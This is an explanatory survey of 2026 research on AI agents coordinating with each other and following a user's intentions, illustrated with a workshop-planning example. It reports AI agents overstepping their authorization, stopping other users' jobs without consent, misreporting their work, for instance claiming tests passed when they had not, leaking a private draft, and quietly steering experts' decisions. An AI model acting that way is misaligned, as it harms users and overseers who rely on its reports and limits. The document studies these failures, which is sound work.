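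In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents turn repeated problems into rules that software enforces. An agent proposes a rule, the system checks that it can carry the rule out, and the rule takes effect after approval. Each rule specifies when it applies, who is responsible, what evidence they must produce and what happens if they don't. In one project, repeated failures led an agent to propose, at step 12, that anyone who changed a shared interface (the part of a program that other parts rely on) must compare it with the written specification and supply up-to-date test results. The system first enforced this rule at step 26, and the agents amended it twice as the work continued.

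On CooperBench, Relic's two agents still had one feature each and their own workspaces, and neither was in charge. But they reviewed each other's changes and tested the merged version, and both had to confirm the same final version before submitting it. They solved 371 of 469 pairs of features, or 79.1%. On the same pairs, GPT-5.5 agents solved 59.1% as two equal partners and 74.4% with a lead.

The 469 pairs exclude 183 that Du and colleagues judged to be faulty. In nine of those, for example, the instructions called an option "compress" but the tests expected "compression", which the agents could not have discovered by working together. Excluding such pairs is reasonable, but Du and colleagues made these judgements while they were running Relic, and the exclusions affect the ranking. On the 616 pairs for which Relic had a result before the exclusions, Relic solved 63.0% and the GPT-5.5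 team with a lead solved 63.5%. Relic also ran on a different model, Claude Opus 4.6.

A smaller comparison used that model throughout. On 47 pairs, one agent alone solved 26, two ordinary partners solved 13, and two partners using Relic solved 28. The difference between 26 and 28 could easily be chance, but the difference between 13 and 28 is much less likely to be. Since the model was the same, Relic must have improved the conditions the agents worked under rather than their underlying ability. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the rules, because the agents also had a merged version they could test.

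Another experiment better isolates the effect of the rules. Du and colleagues gave a fixed set of rules to new agents, running on GPT-5.6 Terra, that had no memory of why anyone had adopted them. Without the rules, the agents' software passed 25.4% of its tests. It passed 34.6% when the agents had the rules as text, and 41.2% when a program also enforced them. So reading the rules helped the agents, and enforcing them probably helped further.

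In a third experiment, a single agent worked on 25 programs under a fixed set of such rules. The software blocked 40 of the agent's actions. In 26 cases the agent had changed the code since its last check, and in 14 it was about to treat a failed or unavailable check as a success. The second kind of block would have helped the partner waiting for the bypass check.

Someone who relies on the agents may not care whether the model or the software makes them keep their commitments. On the functional view of intention, we might even say that the whole system is committed. But then the commitment lasts only as long as the software is in place, and someone who pairs the same model with a partner without that software shouldn't expect the same reliability. In Relic's main experiment, the rules raised the share of fully completed requirements from 14.1% to 19.8% but used 70% more tokens.

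### Better programmers, not always better partners

Models differ in how well they work together, even when they are equally good alone. In *AsynCodeBench*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with publicly available weights on 19 programming tasks. They identified 52 dependencies, places where one agent's code works only if another agent's code does what it should, and checked each one separately. Six models passed more tests as a team than alone, and four passed fewer. This comparison favoured teams because it used the best of four ways of organising each team.

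Ordinary tests often missed the failures. When a manager agent could advise the others but not edit their code, teams passed 48.0% of the tests on average but satisfied only 18.8% of the dependencies. In 26 of 190 results, a team passed at least 80% of the tests without satisfying any dependencies.

Newer models were better at programming but not always at working in a team. Qwen3.6-27B satisfied 36.8% of the dependencies alone and 63.2% in a team with a manager that could also repair code. Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, satisfied 77.2% alone but only 64.9% in the same kind of team.

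Teams do very well on some other kinds of work. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents working on the same problem share their findings in a common folder. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents together wrote a program for recognising handwritten digits in 1,957 bytes, beating the best human solution of 2,461. These agents depended on each other less than CooperBench's pairs did, because only one of them had to succeed. If one found a shorter program, the others could run it themselves, and no agent had to rely on another's promise to finish a missing part. Park and colleagues also found that independent agents could do better than teams when computing power was limited or progress was hard to measure.

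A clear hierarchy also makes it easier for agents to work together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with defined requests and results, but struggle when they must treat each other as lasting partners with their own goals. Even with a hierarchy, a team may not be worth the money. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at two levels of effort, working alone and leading subordinate agents. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons.

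### When every agent has its own user

The agents in those studies worked towards a common result. If the workshop's speaker and caterer also use agents, Mira's agent will have to deal with agents working for other people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen studied this situation in *Worse Together* (2026), using 77 simulated scenarios with up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. They have prepared 74 of these for release as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

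The scenarios come from four settings. In the first, researchers' agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers' agents compete to get their changes into a release before a deadline. In the third, patients' agents seek urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, where each new booking displaces a routine one. In the fourth, agents place a group food order or book a trip, and one user has a particular request. The table compares a coordinator serving everyone with separate agents that could message each other. The figures are percentages of the best possible result for the first two settings and success rates for the clinic.

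| Setting | Opus 5: one coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured the user's request about twice as often. Some of its advantage came from better information, since it started with everyone's requests in one context. But information doesn't explain everything. When patients' details arrived over several calls, at least one agent had eventually learned every relevant fact in 80% of the cases where Opus 5's agents missed an urgent deadline.

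The failures varied with the setting and the model. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Nobody had taken responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. GPT and Qwen agents were more active, but they stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually had better overall results, though that would not help a user whose job was stopped.

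When agents placed group orders, they often failed to honour a request because they hadn't read the message. Someone had sent the request to the ordering agent in 94–99% of runs, but it was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47–67%. Agents honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it was in their context and 19–36% of the time when it wasn't. Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the runs, according to a Claude model whose judgements the researchers hadn't checked against human ones.

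No single fix worked everywhere. A lead agent improved the use of the computing budget, but making a lead responsible for placing group orders helped no more than rerunning the orders. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages worked better, rescuing 73.1% of Opus 5's failed orders, compared with 45.5% for a plain rerun. At the clinic, the agents improved when Paliskara and colleagues told them to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, though the coordinator did not have these instructions.

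### A promise that a partner can check

Successful pairs in CooperBench made better agreements. In some pairs, the agents divided the work and both confirmed the division. In others, they assigned exact lines of code to each agent, or one agent offered its partner a choice between two complete plans. The instructions told agents to discuss who would edit which lines, although Khatua and colleagues describe these habits as unprompted. The habits were rare, and the pairs that used them may have succeeded for other reasons. Still, each habit addresses a failure that occurred in other runs.

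Suppose the speaker's agent tells Mira's agent, "I'll sort out the hotel." Mira's agent doesn't know which hotel, which night or who is paying, so it can't plan around the promise or tell whether the speaker's agent has kept it. A more specific promise would be to book one room at the Station Hotel for Thursday night, at the speaker's expense, by noon on Wednesday.

Mira's agent should then confirm that it has taken the hotel off its list. Until it does, the speaker's agent can't rule out that the message is unread, as so many were in the group orders, and that the speaker will end up with two rooms. The reply should repeat the night and the hotel.

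Even a specific promise that both agents have confirmed can end like the bypass check, marked as done with nothing to support it. So once the room is booked, the speaker's agent should forward the hotel's own confirmation, and Mira's agent should compare it with the programme. Mira's agent has to read the confirmation carefully, because the wrong default in the city-grouping task was in a message where either agent could have noticed it. If Mira later moves the workshop again, the confirmation will still be genuine but for the wrong night, so both agents will have to check it again.

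## When the person changes, corrects or limits the task

Mira revises the goal when she gives a new date. She can also add to the goal, retract part of it, or restrict how the agent pursues the goal, and each change affects the agent's plan differently.

When the person moves a workshop from Friday to the following Tuesday, the agent has to find every arrangement that depended on the date. It must change the room, lunch and hotel bookings, but not necessarily the number of vegan meals. The agent can tell which arrangements to change only if it knows why it made each one, and it should ask before making any cancellation that carries a fee.

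An addition is usually easier to handle. If Mira also wants a sign-language interpreter, the agent can keep the bookings but must check that the stage has space for two people and that $6,000 still covers everything.

When a person drops part of a plan, the change can affect more of the plan than it seems to. If Mira decides not to film the talks, the agent should cancel the camera crew and reconsider anything it chose for the crew's sake, such as a more expensive room with better lighting.

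A restriction such as "don't pay anyone without asking me" keeps the goal the same but rules out some ways of reaching it. The agent can finish an added task, but this restriction applies to every payment until the workshop is over. Somebody will notice if the agent forgets the interpreter, but if it forgets the restriction, it will keep working, as happened in Yue's inbox, and Mira may find out only from her bank statement. A restriction can also make part of the plan impossible, for instance when a venue demands a deposit at midnight while Mira is asleep. The agent should then wait and tell her what happened, even if that means losing the room, because she may have meant the rule for exactly this case.

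### The old address in the box

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested additions, revisions and retractions in 165 web tasks on sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, splits each original request into an opening request and a later message that together mean the same thing. The opening request leaves something out, gets something wrong or asks for something extra, and the later message corrects it.

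The agent first carried out the opening request alone. The researchers then replayed that run up to a set point, by default 60% of the way through, inserted the message and let the agent continue. They also scored the runs without the message against the final request. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, calculated from the researchers' counts. Results without the message are in brackets.

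| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3-235B | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

The success rate rose quickly during the first ten or so actions after the message and then levelled off. After an addition, for example, Opus had completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty.

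These figures don't measure how much harm the interruptions did, because the researchers don't report how often each agent succeeded when it had the whole request from the start. Some of the tasks may have been too hard even without interruptions. Opus's results with three changes of mixed types, one after another, are a better clue. It completed only 42% of the tasks, although the final requests were the same. But the opening requests were also further from what the user wanted.

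The retractions are a weaker test than the revisions. The researchers required every message to change the right answer, yet Opus completed 30% of the retraction tasks without receiving the message, so many of the retractions can't have mattered much. Some seemed to lower performance. Mistral completed 21 of the retraction tasks without the message and failed 10 of those 21 with it, though some of those failures may be ordinary variation between runs.

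Replanning required few extra actions. After an addition, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, while the extra text generated ranged from 38 tokens for Qwen to about 1,700 for Haiku. Revisions and retractions often shortened the work. Opus took an average of 4.4 fewer actions after a revision and 8.1 fewer after a retraction, presumably because it could stop looking for the wrong thing. However, these measures don't include costs like the deposit Mira would lose on Friday's room.

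An agent can accept a change without carrying it out. In one example, a user asked how walking to Carnegie Mellon University compared with driving, then added that the journey should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" box and reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the box and recalculated the route before answering. Mira's agent could make the same mistake as the failed run by replying "Tuesday, understood" and then sending the caterer a form that still has Friday on it.

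The six models' success rates are probably out of date, because all six date from 2025 and current agents are much more capable. The benchmark also doesn't test restrictions.

### What developers objected to

Developers often give coding agents restrictions. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions that developers had published, from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026.

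The researchers couldn't observe what developers wanted, so they looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 read each session and recorded these episodes, quoting the messages as evidence. A second pass discarded nearly half of the records because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of those and judged 93% genuine. The table gives the four types of episode most directly related to following a person's wishes. An episode can have more than one type.

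| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | Built infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | Said that tests had succeeded when they hadn't |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Treated a question about the code as permission to change it |

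In 44% of the misread-intent episodes, the developer had left an important gap in the request, so a question might have helped. In constraint violations, however, the developer had already stated the rule. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of these violations to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. They attribute only 4.3% of all episodes to lost context, which suggests that forgetting is a smaller problem than we might expect from Yue's case. But an agent that has lost a rule can look just like one that ignored it, and GPT-5.4's labels for causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

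In 90.5% of episodes, the harm was wasted effort and lost trust for the developer. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those, the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation.

Only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution. Of these, 91.49% were resolved after the developer pushed back, and 2.99% by agents correcting themselves. The self-correction rate is low partly because an episode enters the study only if a developer objects, so an agent that catches its own mistake first will usually not appear. Some problems may also have been fixed without a visible resolution, since a developer whose code finally works may move on to the next request.

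The number of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but constraint violations and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Agents seem to have improved less at following rules and reporting honestly than at writing correct code, though the growing share doesn't mean that either problem became more frequent. Both the models and the ways people used them changed over this period, and the trend doesn't separate their effects.

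Chat logs can miss an agent's mistakes, because the developer may repair the work by hand without saying so or never notice that the agent broke a rule. In 26.85% of episodes, the log didn't show why the agent had failed. It can also be hard to tell from a log whether a developer is correcting a misunderstanding or has changed her mind after seeing the result. The agent should apply a correction to other work based on the same misunderstanding, but a change of mind may not affect that work.

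### Within the limits

An agent's scope is the set of actions a person has authorised it to take. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within scope when the software doesn't stop them from leaving it. They built AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks, by expanding 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its scope. Each task specifies an instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions that the user hasn't authorised. In one, the agent may read a forum to solve a programming problem but may not post there from the user's account. Agents can ask a simulated user questions.

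The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in three agent programs, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, program and effort, but higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

Zhang and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they say that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. They built the tasks from cases where agents had already overstepped, and everyday tasks may lead agents to overstep less often. But the test could also miss some overstepping, because it counts only the unauthorised actions it lists.

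Agents overstepped about as often when the action would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%), a difference that could be due to chance. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions planted in the task (17.6%). So for Mira, protecting the agent from hostile emails won't be enough, because it may also overstep when a booking site is slow or a deadline is close.

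Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may well help, since the simulated user refused any unauthorised action the agent proposed. But the researchers didn't assign agents to ask, and some tasks may have made the limits more obvious, leading agents both to ask more and to overstep less.

Clear rules make it easier to know when to ask. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three models with written rules scored between 97.3% and 100% on deciding whether to act or ask, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. But in this test the models only judged proposed actions. When models had the tools to act, how often they called the proposed tool was almost unrelated to how well their decisions agreed with people's. An agent might correctly tell Mira that a deposit needs her approval and still pay it without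 asking while booking.

Agents can ask too many questions as well as too few. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used 163,487 Reddit posts to develop a taxonomy of 23 ways agents disappoint the people who delegate to them. Two of these are "under-escalation", where the agent takes a consequential step without asking, and "over-escalation", where it asks when it should have gone ahead. The posts contained 276 reports of the first and 81 of the second, but people choose what to complain about on Reddit, so these numbers don't show how often each happens.

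The researchers then had 73 experienced users rate the failures, with 14 to 17 people rating each type. Users gave over-escalation an average severity of only 1.93 out of 5, and they rated under-escalation among the failures that were both more serious and harder to notice. This suggests that an agent in doubt should usually ask.

Permission means less, though, if the person doesn't know what she is permitting. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combines interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners, finds that they decide by rules of thumb about risk, scope and familiarity rather than by fully assessing what the agent is about to do. After a dozen requests to hold a room, Mira might approve the thirteenth without noticing that it is non-refundable. She could instead agree in advance, for example, that the agent may place refundable holds and spend up to $200 without asking, but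 may never write to the speaker.

### A teammate that acts first

An advance agreement works less well for an agent that looks for its own tasks, because nobody can list them all beforehand. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied such an agent at Google. Over five months, it joined more than 20 teams, followed their chats and documents, and filed bugs or scheduled meetings without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

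The agent could be useful. It suggested a meeting when a discussion dragged on, and one participant said it had found a bug in a way no human would have tried. But it also mistook differences between successive versions of documents for contradictions, and left so many comments that it disrupted several developers' morning. It tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports. When someone asked a colleague how her poster was going, the agent posted a link to the unfinished draft, which she hadn't wanted anyone to see.

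The agent had access to the poster, but that didn't give it permission to share it. People often leave such restrictions unstated because a colleague would know them. An agent can learn them from corrections, but only if it retains those corrections. One participant said that when the team told the agent to respond less, it agreed, but "I have no idea where that updated in her memory".

An agent's initiative can also give partners false beliefs about each other. A participant described posting requests for help in a group chat. When the agent reacted first, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with the problem and said nothing, although the agent wasn't helping.

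Teams also have to decide whose instructions the agent should follow. One participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. If Mira and a co-organiser both direct the agent, one may add something that breaks a restriction the other set, and the agent shouldn't settle the conflict by obeying whoever wrote last.

Several participants wanted the agent to earn its freedom gradually, like a new employee who starts with easy tasks. But Qadri and colleagues also found that the agent did some things very well and others very badly, so a hundred accurate bug reports might tell a team little about whether to let it share drafts. The interviews come from one company and don't measure how common these problems were.

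An agent that never took the initiative would avoid these mistakes but also miss chances to help. In one test in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a supplier announces that prices will rise by 9% on Monday, the day a colleague on leave plans to place an approved order worth £18,640. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early, saving £1,677. In a closer study of six recent models, the agent never noticed the need in 88 of 91 failures. When an agent did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. The test's three closed models took the initiative in 92% of runs on quiet days but only 72% on busy ones.

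Placing the order was helpful because the colleague had already decided to buy, and only the date changed. If they had been waiting until Monday to correct the quantity, the same purchase would have been an expensive mistake. To take useful initiative, the agent therefore needs to notice the opportunity and know why its colleague chose Monday.

### When the agent changes the person's mind

Sometimes the agent changes what the person wants. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial that tested the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In the trial, which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, 50 professional analysts each used Claude Code to estimate how well an advisory programme had worked for a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended expanding or ending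 the programme.

The analysts had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). The analysts didn't know that, for each of these decisions and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

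Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time in the four decisions about method, when chance would give 50%. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other side than if it agreed with them. The agent's leaning on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. So an agent may influence a conclusion more through the choices that lead to it than by arguing for it directly.

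Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, since both options were defensible. The analysts may also have had good reason to trust it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 6% of analyses made with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% without it. This comparison is less reliable than the main result because the trial randomised which option the agent favoured, but not who had an agent.

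More worryingly, the analysts' explanations rarely revealed the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They might have left the agent out because people don't usually credit tools, but readers of their reports still couldn't have told where the reasoning came from.

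Experts don't always defer in this way. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes security analysts who used an AI system's drafts when investigating alerts. Analysts who deleted the system's recommendation still kept a median of 94.2% of the draft, compared with 97.2% for those who accepted it. People can evidently use an agent's work without accepting its judgement. A separate recommendation may also be easier to reject than an argument made during the work.

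Suppose Mira hasn't decided whether the main speaker should give a talk or join a panel. The agent argues for a panel, she agrees, and it books four microphones. On Bratman's account, the agent is following her intention, because she settled the question, even though the agent gave her a reason to choose the panel. Partners often settle things by persuading each other. The agent would have worked around her only if it had tricked her or booked the microphones before she could object.

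But her agreement is now poor evidence that the agent understands what she wants. An agent that talked her into whatever it was already going to do would never appear to misread her. If she would still choose the panel after hearing the best case for a talk and learning that the agent's preference was arbitrary, its influence did her no harm. Otherwise, the agent is carrying out an intention that she holds only because she heard one side.

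IT之家 reports that the researchers suggest two remedies: the agent can give the strongest arguments for both options, or ask for the person's view before offering its own. Neither is worth doing for every choice. Mira probably wants a simple recommendation about the caterer, but the format of the workshop is part of what she is trying to achieve, so the agent should ask for her view first. It could also note on their shared page that the panel was its own suggestion. If she later says she would prefer a talk after all, it shouldn't defend the panel by telling her she wanted it.

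## What separates tracking an intention from imitating cooperation

An agent that talks Mira into a panel can look as if it had understood her all along, and so can one that has only learned what helpful assistants usually say and do. We need definitions because her satisfaction doesn't distinguish either of them from an agent that tracks what she wants.

To track a partner's intention, an agent must keep an estimate of it, update that estimate on evidence and use it to guide action. An agent imitates cooperation when it produces the words and moves of a cooperative partner, but these don't depend on what its actual partner intends. An imitator need not be deceptive or unhelpful. If nearly everyone who runs a workshop wants a vegan option, an agent that always orders one will usually be right about Mira without having learned anything about her. An agent can also do both at once, for example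 by tracking what Mira intends for the budget while handling the speaker as it would for any other organiser.

### Obeying, predicting and agreeing

Instructions are often the best evidence of what someone wants, but following them isn't the same as tracking the person's intention. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li et al., 2021) describes two people at a table. One exclaims "the glass!" and the other moves her glass away from the edge. Nobody told her to move anything, but she could work out what to do from what they both saw and would both want. An agent that only obeys can't do this, and it will also carry out an instruction that no longer serves its purpose, such as booking a hotel for the original date after the speaker's trip has moved.

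Still, estimating what Mira wants doesn't give the agent permission to act. If she has told it not to pay without asking, it must ask even when it is 99% sure she would agree.

Predicting a partner's next move is also different from tracking their intention. An agent can predict from her habits that Mira will open her email at nine without knowing what she hopes to find there. Knowing a partner's goal doesn't guarantee a good prediction either. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two drivers who meet on a narrow road and, both trying to avoid a crash, swerve to the same side. In one of the paper's games, two agents scored only when they chose different options. They scored 0 out of 75 points when each assumed that the other wasn't thinking about its partner, and all 75 when only one of them reasoned about its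 partner.

An agreeable agent would approve whichever day Mira suggested, Thursday or Friday. An agent that tracks what she wants sometimes has to object, for instance because Friday's room holds only 30 people.

### Reasoning backwards from a train timetable

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, model how people infer goals from actions. If we know what someone wants, we can work out roughly what she will do, assuming that she acts fairly sensibly. Inverse planning reasons in the other direction, from what she did to what she probably wants:

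P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The probability of a goal given an action is proportional to the probability of the action given the goal, times the goal's prior (how probable the goal was before the action).

Suppose the speaker has said that she can come only on Friday. The agent gives a probability of 0.5 to Mira wanting to keep the speaker and 0.5 to her wanting to save money by staying with Thursday and finding someone local. It then sees Mira look up Friday trains, which it estimates she would do with probability 0.6 if she wanted to keep the speaker and 0.1 if she wanted to save money. Multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.30 and 0.05. Since 0.30 is about 86% of the total, the agent should now be about 86% confident that Mira wants to keep the speaker.

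This should change what the agent does next. Suppose it can hold a room for Friday by paying a non-refundable $150 fee, which Mira's spending limit allows. The hold is worth $100 to her after the fee if she wants to keep the speaker, but she loses the $150 if she wants to save money. Answering a question takes attention she values at $30.

| Average value to Mira | Before she looks up trains | After |
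|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Hold the room at once | –$25 | $64 |
| Ask, and hold it only if she wants the speaker | $20 | $56 |

So if the agent has seen the search, it should hold the room and tell her it has done so. Otherwise, it should ask her. She might then ask what a local speaker would charge. If that question is six times as likely when she wants to save money, the estimate falls back to 50%, and the agent should ask her before doing anything more.

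*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule to decide when a kitchen robot should ask a question. When someone says she wants a quick Italian dinner and starts boiling water, the robot infers that she is probably making pasta and fetches some.

*CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) describes how older systems could consider only goals that a programmer had listed. Newer ones often have a language model judge how likely an action would be under each goal, as in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025). This makes inverse planning practical for something like a workshop, but the estimates are only as good as the model's judgements. The agent also can't infer a goal it hasn't thought of, however much evidence it has, so the figure of 86% is badly misleading if Mira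 was looking up trains for a weekend away.

### A goal that only one player knows

An agent also needs the right attitude to the goal it infers. As Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but it should then want them to have coffee rather than want it for itself.

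They express this as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the human's goal, but only the human knows the goal. The robot therefore has a reason to learn the goal, and the human has a reason to teach it.

In one example, the human makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that saw two paperclips might conclude that she strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but the robot can infer that she has little preference and make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

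People with an attentive partner have a reason to act in ways that show what they want, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes robots that take this into account when interpreting people's actions. If Mira knows that the agent can see her searches, looking up Friday trains may be a deliberate hint, which makes it stronger evidence of her plans than a private search.

Hadfield-Menell's team also proves that the players can do as well as possible even if the robot chooses its actions based only on the current state of the world and its belief about the human's goal. In theory, then, an agent could forget its entire conversation with Mira and do just as well, provided it kept the right estimate of everything she wants, including her limits.

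However, the 2016 definition assumes that the human's goal never changes. Under that assumption, an agent that had spent weeks collecting evidence for Thursday could dismiss Mira's first move towards Friday as a slip. To track her intention, it has to allow at every step that she may have changed her mind.

Early assistance games had very few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals, each a different house design. The assistant sees what the player builds but not the design. With a simulated player, the assistant raised the share of the house that got built from 70.8% to 79.8% and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

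In one case, the assistant made the walls too tall. The player broke a single block, and the assistant lowered the rest of the walls on its own. An assistant that only obeyed would have applied the correction to just that block.

### Which stag are we hunting?

Sometimes partners have to choose a goal together when any of several would do. In *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022), 33 students played a hunting game in groups of three. The stags ran faster than the hunters, so the hunters did best if they all chased the same one, but they had to choose it without communicating.

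In the researchers' "Imagined We" model, each hunter imagines the group as a single mind that controls all three bodies. At every moment, the hunter does the following:

1. It picks a stag, favouring the ones that "we" are most likely to be chasing.
2. It plans how all three hunters should chase that stag, and does its own part.
3. It observes what everyone actually did and updates its estimate by the same rule as in inverse planning.

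The three hunters never share a mind, but their separate estimates tend to converge.

Tang and colleagues compared this model with hunters trained only to earn a shared reward. The two kinds of hunter were identical when there was one stag. The reward-sharing hunters did worse with two stags and worse still with four, even though they had been trained separately for each number. The Imagined We hunters reused their one-stag training and did about as well as they had with one stag. People did best of all with four stags, perhaps because they sometimes split up when two hunters already had a stag under control, which the Imagined We hunters never do.

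The model needs one change before it would suit Mira's agent. An Imagined We hunter counts its own moves as evidence of what "we" intend, which is harmless when the hunters don't care which stag they catch. But if the agent had booked Thursday's room by mistake, it would take the booking as a sign that "we" want Thursday. The agent should instead count only Mira's reaction to the booking as evidence of her goal.

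### Knowing that it will be Rock

An accurate estimate is no use to a partner if the agent doesn't act on it. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had language models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B predicted that move 96.8% of the time, so it could have won almost every round. Instead, it scored about 0.97 points a round less than perfect play, roughly as badly as if it had chosen at random.

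Riemer and colleagues use "literal theory of mind" for the ability to predict another's behaviour or report their mental states, and "functional theory of mind" for the ability to choose one's own actions based on that behaviour. They measure the literal kind by prediction errors and the functional kind by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best response to its particular partner.

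An agent can also have the functional ability without the literal one. A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 predicted only 63.7% of the moves but lost just 0.07 points a round. These models are now old, but the distinction applies to any agent. Some researchers use the distinction differently. For example, *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) counts forecasting how a conversation will continue as functional, although a forecast is an answer rather than an action.

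In August 2026, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues tried to connect estimates to actions in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*. A language model plans for one cook in a simulated kitchen. A separate program watches the other cook and uses inverse planning to estimate which job that cook is doing, such as chopping or washing up. When the program is confident of its estimate and the other cook does something that doesn't fit, the program interrupts the language model's current job and makes the model plan again.

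In an open kitchen, this agent identified its partner's job correctly 79% of the time, and a rival language-model agent did so 78% of the time. But even when the rival was right, it chose or continued an unsuitable job in 41% of its decisions, compared with 20% for the new agent. Goel's team also tried using the estimate in different ways. With one group of partners, the average scores were:

| How the agent used the estimate | Score |
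|---|---|
| In the prompt and to interrupt | 1,533 |
| Only to interrupt | 1,405 |
| Only in the prompt | 1,190 |
| Not at all | 1,080 |

The scores varied widely between games, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Replanning every ten steps scored about as well (1,490) but required 43 new plans per game instead of 2.

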